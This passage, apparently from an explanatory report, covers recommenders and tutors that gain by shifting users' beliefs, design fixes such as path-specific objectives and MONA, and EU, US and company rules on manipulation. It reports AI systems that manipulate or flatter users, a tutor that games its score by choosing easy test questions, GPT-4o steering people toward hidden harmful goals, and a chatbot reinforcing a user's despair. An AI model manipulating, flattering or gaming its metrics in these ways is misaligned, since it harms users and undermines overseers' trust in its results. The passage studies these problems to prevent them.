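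This works only if the model describes the original user. Suppose engineers train it on the records of similar people who were each shown three scandal videos in a row. Those people clicked on 40% of the first videos and 70% of the second and third, an average of 60%. A model that learned this average would rate scandal above cooking, and the feed would go back to showing scandal. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the feed offered it on its own. That may be hard to learn, since most people in a platform's records have already seen thousands of posts.

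A frozen model also goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine a user who becomes interested in politics of her own accord and starts occasionally clicking on political posts. A feed that relied on her old preferences would serve her poorly by continuing to show her very little politics. Ideally the model would follow the changes she makes herself and ignore those the feed causes, but Kasirzadeh and Evans consider telling them apart an unsolved problem.

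The company could update the model every month. A feed that planned only as far as the next update would still gain nothing from changing her, but one that planned further ahead could gain by turning her into a scandal enthusiast, because the updated model would then reflect her new interest. The incentive could also return if the company kept whichever version of the feed got the most clicks over a year, much as the incentive did when Krueger and colleagues copied their best-scoring recommenders.

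Two experiments in online shopping give a rough idea of how much fresh data is worth. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a shop that began refreshing its customer profiles weekly instead of monthly and basing them on two years of behaviour instead of one. The value of goods sold rose by 1.37% (95% CI 0.71 to 2.03). The shop also introduced a new method of building the profiles at the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from the weekly refresh.

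*Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization* (2026) reports a test of a profile that covered about a year of behaviour but apparently left out the latest 60 days. Adding it to a ranking system raised engagement by 1.16% among people who were browsing, so tastes from two months ago are evidently still informative. The test doesn't show that old tastes could replace recent ones, because the shop added the profile to a system that already worked well. Tastes in clothes or furniture may also change more slowly than an interest in politics does during an election.

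### Moving recommenders between audiences

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive from a system without modelling anyone's opinions. Their method, context swapping, trains several recommenders in parallel, each with its own audience, and moves every recommender to a different audience after each step. If a recommender gives up clicks now to make its readers more predictable, it will have moved to another audience before the benefit arrives, so the benefit will go to a different recommender.

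When programs are swapped in the prisoner's dilemma test, a program that cooperates loses half a point and the program that replaces it gains one point. Cooperators no longer outscore other programs, so population-based training is no more likely to copy them than their rivals. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, although groups of ten programs with copying at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

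The method did not work well in the simulated news feed. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt suggest two reasons in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Each recommender eventually returns to audiences it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive to influence them but does not remove it. The audiences also grow less alike over time, which makes it harder to infer from one audience how another would have developed. When the researchers reran the simulation, swapping at first slowed the change in readers' interests because the recommenders learned more slowly. But practice with many audiences eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and interests then changed more.

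Context swapping also assumes that the audiences don't affect each other. This is easy to arrange in a simulation but doubtful on a social network, where people in different groups read each other's posts.

### Leaving one route out of the score

Farquhar and colleagues propose a more general design, which they call a path-specific objective. Designers first decide which parts of the world are delicate. They then score each possible action by the reward it would bring if the delicate parts developed as they would have after some default action, while everything else responded normally to the action being scored.

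In simplified notation, an ordinary system maximises E[U(a, Z_a)], where a is the action, U is the total reward and Z_a is the delicate state that follows from the action. A path-specific objective replaces this with E[U(a, Z_b)], where Z_b is the delicate state that would follow from a default action b. The score therefore excludes the action's effect on the delicate state, so the system has no instrumental control incentive over that state.

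Their example is a program trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but someone is standing on that path, beside a river. An ordinary program pushes her into the river and takes the short way. If the designers instead score actions as if she were still on the path, the short way earns nothing even after a push, so the program goes the long way round.

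If she falls in for some other reason, though, the program takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that acted at random a tenth of the time. It occasionally pushed her in by accident and then took the cleared path, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43.

They say that this responsiveness is often what we want, and it does help with the problem of stale preferences. A feed that based each new choice on a reader's current opinions could keep up with her if she became interested in politics. But it would also adapt to changes it had caused by accident. If it drew her into conspiracy theories, it could keep serving them because she now clicked on them.

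Designers also have to choose the default. They can use the state as it is now, a rule for how it normally develops, or its likely course under some trusted policy, such as random recommendations. Everitt's frozen model holds the state fixed, and context swapping is a restricted use of a trusted policy. Farquhar and colleagues consider the trusted policy the most principled option, although it brings back the difficulty of choosing a baseline.

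The method also needs a score that no experiment can measure, except for effects over a single step. To measure it over more steps, a company would have to observe how someone reacts to one series of posts while her opinions develop as if she had seen a different series. The company would therefore have to simulate its users or make strong assumptions about them.

### A tutor that could teach or flatter

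Suppose the designers of an algebra tutor want students to learn the subject and feel able to continue. They score the tutor on a student's mastery plus half her confidence, both measured from 0 to 1. A student starts with mastery of 0.40 and confidence of 0.50.

The tutor can give her an exercise matched to her level, which would raise her mastery to 0.60 and leave her confidence at 0.50. Or it can give her easy work with unearned praise, which would raise her mastery only to 0.45 but her confidence to 0.90.

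| How designers score the tutor | Matched exercise | Easy work and praise | What the tutor picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 | Easy work and praise |
| Confidence held at 0.50 | 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 | 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 | Matched exercise |
| Confidence held at 0.50 and mastery at 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 | 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 | Either, since they tie |

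This tutor works better under a selective ban that covers confidence. A general ban leaves it no way to choose between teaching and flattery, so the argument from maths exercises, that a tutor is useless without an incentive to change beliefs, is correct for this tutor.

A feed can still rank posts when designers hold the reader's opinions fixed. Her clicks depend on the post as well as on her, so she would still click on some posts more than others. The tutor's score depends only on the student's state, so if designers hold all of that state fixed, nothing the tutor does can affect the score.

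They could, however, score the tutor on the exercise it chooses. Suppose students learn best from work slightly above their level, which for this student means a difficulty of about 0.50. They could reward the tutor for choosing exercises close to that difficulty, measured against what she knew before she started. It would then pick an exercise at 0.50 over one at 0.10, but would get no reward for what she went on to learn. In the simulations by Chung and colleagues, a greedy tutor matched difficulty to the student almost as well as one that planned ahead.

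So the claim that tutors need an incentive to change beliefs seems too strong. The designers need to want students to learn, but they can put that aim into the rule for choosing exercises. Older tutors already did this. The Pittsburgh tutors set problems until the estimate for a student reached 0.95, which is a fixed rule that doesn't maximise anything. But such a tutor can't detect its designers' mistakes. If exercises at 0.50 teach nothing, it will keep setting them until a person notices.

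A newer design could bring some of that judgment back. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains a system one step at a time and adds a reward for actions that an overseer expects to turn out well. A teacher might approve a hard exercise because she thinks it will help next month, but the tutor would get no reward for next month's results. The paper uses the criterion of Everitt and colleagues to prove that such a system, unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, has no control incentive over later states.

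The proof leaves one incentive in place, which is to influence the state immediately after the action. A tutoring system could still gain from praise that immediately made a student feel good, particularly if the student gave the approval. The praise would be less likely to sway a teacher who judged the exercise itself.

The designers of the first tutor could change its score to penalize overconfidence, but the new score could still reward the tutor for changing the student's confidence without teaching her anything. Suppose they rewarded mastery minus the gap between confidence and mastery. The matched exercise would then score 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, and the praise, which left the student with confidence of 0.90 and mastery of 0.45, would score 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. But the student began with a score of 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and a discouraging remark that cut her confidence to 0.40 would raise her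 score to 0.40. Few teachers would want a tutor to have that incentive, and holding confidence fixed removes it.

If a school stopped using adaptive software altogether, its students could still follow a fixed sequence. Going by the trial in Taipei, they might do around 0.15 SD worse on average.

### When accidents do the damage

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in the simulated news feed from Krueger and colleagues. They treated readers' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, reasoning that a feed may fairly win loyalty by serving readers well. To choose which recommenders to copy, they scored each one as if readers' interests had followed a baseline.

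Over 100 runs, all three kinds of baseline reduced the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended. The method added less than 15% to training time. These results suggest that an incentive ban would have little effect on accuracy or training time.

It did not stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. Readers' interests change faster if they keep seeing the same topic, which happens when a recommender is good at predicting what they like. Much of the remaining drift came from the feed simply recommending what readers were likely to enjoy.

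Removing an incentive therefore protects people only if their beliefs are stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with the difference between safety and security in computing. Making someone type a file's full name before deleting it prevents accidents but doesn't stop a vandal. Their method of removing incentives suits situations like this, where accidents are already unlikely and the danger is deliberate action.

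A small change to the toy example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the user clicks on cooking videos only 30% of the time, and on scandal 40% of the time as before. A feed that scores videos by her original interests now picks scandal, because she is more likely to click on it. Her interest in scandal still rises to 70%, even though the rise adds nothing to the feed's score.

Farquhar and colleagues raise a similar possibility, in which the posts that most interest someone, given her current beliefs, would also radicalise her. The stability of beliefs can't be proved in general, though a single counterexample can disprove it, so it has to be tested by experiment. The experiment on X is some evidence against complete stability, since the algorithmic feed may have shifted opinions only because it favoured popular posts.

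To catch accidental changes, a rule has to limit effects as well as incentives. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "bounded influence", which allows a system to change people but limits both the total change over a given period and the change in any single step. Both are measured against how the person would have developed under a baseline policy. If researchers can't observe someone's preferences directly, they can compare the choices that person would make in a fixed situation. With a limit of 10 percentage points per step, for example, the jump in the user's interest in scandal from 40% to 70% would break the rule whether or not the feed had an incentive to cause it.

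A cap is a milder form of the effect ban and shares its main weakness. The matched algebra exercise raises mastery by 20 points, so the same limit would forbid it. A cap can also reduce engagement with feeds. In a 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a related penalty lowered engagement by about 30%.

### Which school subjects need protection

Both selective bans and caps need a list of protected beliefs. A belief counts as delicate only if it is hard to write a reward for it. Designers can easily write a reward for a right answer, so most tested skills can stay off the list.

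Farquhar and colleagues give three reasons for this difficulty besides the ones that apply to political opinions. A reward can be unenforceable, for example when a system can alter the mechanism that scores it. It can be illegal, for example when a trading program would profit by moving a market price. Or it can conflict with the system's role, much as we may ask judges to apply the law regardless of the political consequences.

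Even in algebra, a tutor that chooses both the exercises and the test questions can raise its score by choosing easy questions. Rewarding a tutor for students' tested skills is safe only when someone else controls the test.

Other subjects are mixed. The table applies the definition to some examples, and the last column is a judgment a school might dispute.

| What the student might learn or come to think | Can designers write a reward for it? | Should a tutor gain by changing it? |
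|---|---|---|
| The First World War began in 1914 | Yes | Yes |
| How two historians explain its causes | Mostly, though teachers may disagree about marks | Yes, if teachers check the marking |
| Which country was most to blame | No, because informed people disagree | No |
| How a bill becomes law | Yes | Yes |
| Whether 16-year-olds should vote | No | No |
| Humans and chimpanzees share ancestors | Yes, although some families object | Yes |
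| Whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs | Only for describing the evidence accurately | No, beyond describing the evidence |

Evolution is the hardest row for a school to defend politically, but public disagreement alone can't make a belief delicate. If it could, any organised group could remove a topic from the syllabus by objecting loudly. The better test is whether people who know the evidence agree. Someone still has to decide who those people are, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

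History and civics therefore include both tested skills and contested opinions. Designers could reward a tutor for teaching students facts and how to explain arguments, while holding students' opinions at a baseline when they calculate the reward. This would be useful if opinions affected test scores. Suppose students who blame Germany for the war find it easier to remember German troop movements, and the test has many questions on those. An ordinary tutor could then earn more reward by strengthening that opinion, but a path-specific objective would remove that gain.

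But facts alone can change an opinion, as the ten findings about the reactor did, and a student new to the subject may have no settled view, which would make them easier to persuade. China's new politics textbooks changed students' opinions of markets and democracy. The assumption that opinions are stable probably holds less well for students in a history class than for adults reading the news. An incentive ban would do little in such a class unless teachers also checked which facts and arguments each route through the course contained.

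To hold a student's opinion at a baseline, a tutor also needs some estimate of that opinion. It keeps a running estimate of how well the student knows each rule of algebra, but not of whom the student blames for the war. To obey the ban in this way, a school might have to survey pupils' political views regularly and store the answers. Many parents would object to that more than to the influence the ban was meant to prevent. Giving every student the same fixed set of readings, chosen by teachers, may be a simpler protection.

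### What companies lose without personal data

The evidence for these designs comes from simulations, and no large platform seems to have published a live trial of path-specific objectives. The closest commercial evidence is about a much stronger restriction, where companies stop using personal data to choose what people see.

The largest losses were at Alibaba, the Chinese online shop. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, researchers working with the company barred its home page algorithm from using personal data for 555,800 randomly chosen customers. The click rate on recommendations fell by 75.3%, page views by 33.6% and the value of sales by 81.1%, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school of one of the researchers.

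The number of different products recommended on the home page fell from about 4 million to around 280,000, and the top 1,000 filled 90% of the recommendation slots. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their sales value, compared with 79% for leading sellers. The ban covered only home page recommendations, so the figures may not show much about what people bought by searching. A company that faced a permanent ban would also have time to design a better page to show everyone. Even so, a shop with millions of products clearly depends on information about its shoppers.

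Netflix would lose much less. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model built from the viewing of 2 million American users. The model predicts that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended the most popular titles to everyone, by 16% if it recommended titles at random, and by 4% if it went back to the kind of personalised system it used a decade earlier. The researchers, all employed or paid by Netflix, checked the model against a randomised experiment on how viewers switch between types of programme, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results.

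These losses seem small relative to the share of Netflix viewing that recommendations drive, which is about 80% according to Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. One reason is that someone who has sat down to watch television will usually find something. Netflix also has only about 7,000 titles in America, and viewers can still search or continue a series they have started.

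An incentive ban would let Netflix keep using what it knows about people's tastes, so it should reduce the system's effectiveness less than any of these changes would. Zielnicki and colleagues provide some support for this. They compared users who received a recommendation for a title with average users who didn't, and asked why the first group was more likely to watch it. About 51% of the difference was because those users were more interested in the title anyway, and 42% was because Netflix had picked people on whom a recommendation would have a larger effect. The effect a recommendation would have on anyone accounted for only 7%.

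Most of the value therefore seems to come from matching titles to tastes that viewers already have. But the model infers those tastes from what people watched before, and Netflix recommended much of that, so the model can't measure how much Netflix gains from having shaped viewers' tastes over the years.

Personalisation also increased use of a children's reading app. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in an app where editors had been choosing the same stories for everyone in a grade. Personalised recommendations raised reading in that section of the app by about 60% and use of the whole app by 14%. Children who used the app heavily and liked unusual stories gained most. The trial measured use, so it doesn't show whether the children became better readers.

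News organisations may lose the least from a ban. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports a 34-day experiment on a traditional news organisation's website. Personalised ranking had modest effects: readers were more likely to click on the articles they saw, and they spent 1.67% longer on an article after clicking. This is perhaps because readers of such a site mostly want the day's main stories, which are the same for everyone. Social media companies would probably lose more, since people spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram when researchers replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first.

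## What existing laws and company rules prohibit

None of the main laws in this area matches the three kinds of ban in the last section. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to a general rule on manipulation. Whether a system violates Article 5(1)(a) of the Act depends on the method it uses and the harm that follows, not on how much it gains from changing people's beliefs.

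The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets each part of the article. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

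### The EU's ban, condition by condition

The article applies to AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU, and only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that as their objective.
3. They do this by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not have made otherwise.
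4. The result is significant harm to her or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The Act doesn't define any of the three techniques. The usual example of a subliminal technique is an image that flashes past too quickly to notice, but the European Commission also includes influence that works in ways the person is unaware of. Taken literally, that covers the algebra tutor that sets harder exercises without telling the student. The Commission also lists "misdirection", in which a system draws attention to some content to keep people from noticing other content. The news recommender that shows only nuclear accidents seems to do much the same thing.

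Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or other weaknesses. Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission says that no person has to have intended this. The ban can still apply if a system learns manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming the human feedback it is trained on. For learning from training data, the guidelines cite the 2023 paper on manipulation by Carroll and colleagues. If the manipulation is "merely incidental", the ban doesn't apply as long as the provider took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist.

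Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A tutor that teaches seven-year-olds that you can't take 5 from 3 arguably does this, so whether it is legal depends on the prohibition's other conditions.

Material distortion means a substantial effect on behaviour. The Commission borrows much of its test from EU consumer law. Authorities should usually consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, although they can look at particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised. They can act before the effect happens if there is enough evidence that it is likely. The Commission also points to a consumer law ruling that accurate information can mislead if the way a company presents it distorts people's decisions, so a company can't defend its feed just by showing that every article in it was true.

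The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To decide whether it is significant, authorities should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and whether the victims are especially vulnerable. Small harms can add up. Authorities should also consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

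### When only a belief changes

Article 5(1)(a) concerns distorted behaviour. The Commission mentions beliefs under the third condition, where it says that an impaired ability to decide can involve the way someone forms opinions and beliefs. A distorted belief can therefore help show that a system broke the law, but it probably isn't enough by itself.

The reader who saw only three alarming findings became too sure that a reactor was dangerous. If she does nothing about it, the article doesn't apply, because she has made no decision. If she sells her shares in the power company at a large loss, she has made a decision and suffered financial harm. If she changes her vote, she has made a decision, but it is hard to say what significant harm she or anyone else has suffered. The Commission allows for broader harm to society, mainly where it compounds harm to individuals.

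So the article seems weakest on political opinions, which are people's main worry about feeds. It would also be hard to apply to the recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained to polarise simulated users. That system might well count as purposefully manipulative, because the Commission accepts that software can pursue a manipulative objective nobody gave it. But the system changed how often they clicked on left-wing or right-wing posts, and a regulator would still have to show that those clicks impaired people's decisions and caused significant harm.

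### Lawful persuasion

The ban does not cover what the European Commission calls lawful persuasion. In lawful persuasion, the persuader is open about what they are doing, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge it for themselves. They can appeal to emotions as well as reason.

Personalised recommendations count as persuasion if they come from transparent algorithms and reflect users' preferences and controls. Most real recommenders don't fully fit that description. For example, X has published the formula that ranks its feed, but few users could work out from it why a particular post appeared. A recommender that doesn't count as persuasion is still banned only if it meets the four conditions. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely, for example, from a music service that infers listeners' moods and picks songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones.

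In an example from education, the Commission says that software using subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster isn't manipulative if it operates transparently and users freely agree to it. This conclusion depends mainly on consent, as does the argument that someone can ask a recommender to get her to learn more mathematics. Consent is a weaker justification when a school requires a pupil to use the software, but the ban still wouldn't apply unless the techniques were likely to do her significant harm.

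A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The Commission gives the example of a game that studies each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to keep them playing compulsively instead of sleeping, exercising or doing schoolwork. It contrasts such games with software that supports children's learning. A language tutor that counts streaks falls between the two, and would probably be legal unless it made children seriously anxious or kept many of them up at night.

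### A maths tutor and a feed under the test

The table applies Article 5(1)(a) to an adaptive maths tutor that is rewarded for right answers and to a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement. The entries are judgments, and the Commission says authorities must assess each case on its facts.

| Condition | Adaptive maths tutor | Engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | Unlikely if the school explains how it picks exercises | Possible if it has learned to exploit users' weaknesses |
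| Material distortion of behaviour | Unlikely, since solving more equations is what it is for | Possible for compulsive use, doubtful for small shifts in opinion |
| Impaired ability to decide | No, unless it misleads students about their ability | Hard to show for an average user |
| Significant harm | Unlikely | Possible for some users, especially children |

The tutor passes easily, even though it has a strong incentive to change what students believe. The feed probably passes in most cases too. The experiments on political feeds found at most small shifts in people's opinions and in their warmth towards the other party. Shifts that small could matter across a whole electorate, but a regulator would struggle to call them a substantial distortion of anyone's behaviour.

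A tutor is more likely to break another part of Article 5, the ban on AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, so it doesn't apply to a tutor that infers frustration from a run of wrong answers. But an EU school can't legally use a tutor that watches a pupil's face through a webcam and sets easier work when she looks frustrated, even if this helps her. The ban applies to the method itself, so no one has to prove harm.

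### Is the ban too narrow?

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised the draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 for leaving central terms undefined. They proposed definitions based on a system's incentives, intent and covertness. They also argued that the ban should cover preferences as well as behaviour, because a system could change what someone likes without immediately changing what she does, and the harmful behaviour might come much later.

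Legislators dropped "personality traits", one of the criticised terms, from the final version of the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. But they kept the focus on behaviour and left the three techniques undefined. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban applies regardless of when the harm appears, which partly addresses the concern about delay. A delay would still make it harder to prove that the system caused the harm.

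Adding preferences may not help much. Franklin and colleagues would ban only the purposeful manipulation or distortion of preferences, so a tutor that led students to enjoy algebra would presumably be allowed. But that would depend almost entirely on the meaning of "manipulate", which philosophers disagree about. Franklin and colleagues also set a very high standard for an informed decision, requiring full comprehension of the relevant information, the alternatives and the possible outcomes. Few adults choosing a video could meet that standard, and a nine-year-old learning fractions would be even less likely to.

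In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) argues that the harm condition will be hard to meet for chatbots. The main example is a Belgian man who took his own life in 2023 after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. News reports said the chatbot had reinforced his despair about the climate. A court applying the Act would have to decide whether the chatbot had manipulated him purposefully, and whether it caused his death, given that he was already unwell. Krook thinks the Act is unlikely to prevent harm that builds up over weeks or months of conversations that each seem insignificant.

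The guidelines weaken the objection about purpose, since the Commission doesn't require anyone to have intended the manipulation. They do much less to resolve the problem of causation, which also arises with feeds because any single post may matter little. Krook cites the British inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a large amount of material about depression and self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest. The coroner concluded that when Molly took her own life, she was depressed and was also being harmed by what she had seen online. Krook treats this as a precedent for the idea that recommendations can cause cumulative harm. The inquest is important evidence that an official fact-finder can reach that conclusion, but inquests don't decide legal liability, and this one took place outside the EU.

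There is still a good case for keeping the ban narrow. The Commission says the scope of Article 5 should be interpreted narrowly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines. A company that can't tell in advance whether its recommender is illegal may stop offering useful features, or stop explaining how they work. A ban on distorting beliefs would also require someone to define undistorted beliefs. That is easy for algebra, but for immigration policy it would give a regulator the job that *Path-Specific Objectives* says no company should have.

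Other EU laws also cover some of the manipulation that a narrow ban leaves out. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices, without requiring significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that data protection law and the Digital Services Act already strictly regulate manipulative practices that use personal data or take place on online platforms. But these laws don't cover everything. For example, a free tutor that a school runs on its own computers may involve no commercial practice and no online platform.

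European Union legislators can extend Article 5 when they agree on a problem. In July 2026 they passed *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. The bans start on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

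### Software that steers learning

The AI Act also has a category of "high-risk" systems, which are legal but must meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The category includes systems that educational institutions use to evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer what a student learns next. An adaptive tutor in a school seems to be a clear example.

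The European Commission's examples make this less certain. In *Education and vocational training*, its web page for companies trying to follow the Act, the deciding factor is often whether the software affects grades.

| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning assistant that reports on pupils' progress after each unit | Yes | Teachers also use the reports to decide final grades |
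| Tool that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | Yes | It helps to determine the level of education a student gets |
| Language app that people use by choice | No | No institution requires it and it leads to no certificate |
| Learning companion for students with dyslexia, autism or ADHD | No | It isn't meant to grade students or assess their learning |

The learning companion adjusts the material and pace to each student, so it steers learning about as much as a maths tutor does. If risk classification depends on grading, the same tutor could be high-risk in a classroom where the teacher uses its mastery estimates for school reports, and unregulated in one where the teacher uses them only to plan lessons. That distinction makes sense if the main danger is an unfair grade. It makes less sense if the danger is what the software leads pupils to believe about history or their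 own ability, because those effects don't depend on whether the teacher records a mark.

The European Commission may settle the matter in fuller guidance. It released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May 2026.

The July 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk rules for education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Legislators explained that technical standards and national systems for checking compliance were running late. Even when the rules apply, they won't forbid a tutor from gaining by changing what pupils believe. They might lead a company to document the risk that its tutor discourages weak students, and to let teachers overrule the tutor.

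### Rules for feeds

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, including how they recommend content. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommenders use and any options users have to change them. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. These platforms also have to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their services, including their recommenders. The Act also bans dark patterns, which are designs that mislead people or push them into choices they don't want to make.

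The option to avoid profiling is helpful but probably limited, since switching off X's algorithm had no measurable effect on the opinions of people who had been using it. So the option may help new users of a platform more than long-time users. A feed without profiling can also be slanted, for instance if it shows everyone the most popular posts and those lean one way.

The Commission plans to go further with a Digital Fairness Act, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*. The proposal is expected to cover dark patterns, influencer marketing, the addictive design of digital products and unfair personalisation. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, also lists the protection of minors among the main topics of debate. Parliament and the member states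 have to agree on a text before it becomes law, so new duties are probably years away.

Some American states regulate feeds more bluntly, though only for minors. California's SB 976, which became law in 2024, bars platforms from giving a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this roughly as a feed that selects or ranks other users' posts based on information about the person or her device. It exempts content she has asked for, such as posts from accounts she follows. New York passed a similar law, the SAFE for Kids Act, the same year.

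These laws depend only on what information a feed uses, so nobody has to prove manipulation, distorted behaviour or harm, as they would under the EU's ban. That makes the laws easier to enforce, but they treat a feed that helps a teenager find astronomy videos the same as one that worsens her anxieties. Adaptive tutors mostly fall outside California's definition because their exercises come from the company or the school, not other users.

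The trade group NetChoice, which represents large technology companies, challenged California's law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected most of the challenge. It held that whether a personalised feed expresses a company's own views depends on how the particular feed works, so NetChoice couldn't defeat the rule on such feeds for all its members at once. The court blocked a separate requirement about hiding the number of likes on a post. Individual companies can still bring their own cases, and the decision didn't settle whether the Constitution protects a feed's ranking.

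As passed, the California law initially covers users whom a platform knows to be minors. From January 2027 it also covers anyone the platform hasn't reasonably determined to be an adult. New York's law was written to take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules for enforcing it. Her office published a draft in September 2025.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own rules

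Many students now use general chatbots as tutors, and the companies that make these chatbots publish rules for their behavior. These rules are stricter than the EU's ban in that they cover influence on beliefs and don't require anyone to show significant harm.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets rules for its models' behaviour, prohibited models from steering users to advance the models' own agenda. Steering included psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and emphasising some viewpoints while leaving out others. A chatbot that told a student only about nuclear accidents to turn her against nuclear power would break this rule, even if she never acted on what she learned. OpenAI also told its models not to flatter users, which should rule out calling a student's careless guess brilliant.

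Under the constitution Anthropic published for its chatbot, Claude, in January 2026, Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and good arguments. It can appeal to emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. As a test, Anthropic suggests that Claude may well be manipulating someone if it wouldn't be comfortable telling her how it is influencing her, or if she would be upset to find out. The constitution rules out even white lies, so a tutor built on Claude that tells a child she can't take 5 from 3 should add "with the numbers we have so far".

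Anthropic also distinguishes between kinds of reliance. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can simply write it. But if they have said they want to improve, Claude should help them learn. This is close to Ashton and Franklin's proposal that software should respect people's meta-preferences.

Businesses that build products on Claude can change much of its behaviour, but Anthropic says they can't make it manipulate users against those users' interests. Some cases are hard to judge under that wording. For example, a school might tell its Claude-based tutor not to reveal that a problem is hard, because one student freezes when she knows. Hiding the difficulty is meant to serve her interests, so it may be allowed, although she might be upset to find out.

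Company rules also have weaknesses. The companies can rewrite them, no regulator enforces them directly, and models may not follow them. In the experiment with hidden aims, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o steered people towards harmful goals that researchers had given it, although newer models may behave better. The rules also mainly cover what the chatbot itself says and does. A company can put a chatbot that follows them inside a language app and still use streaks, reminders and a lesson order tuned to keep people practising past midnight.
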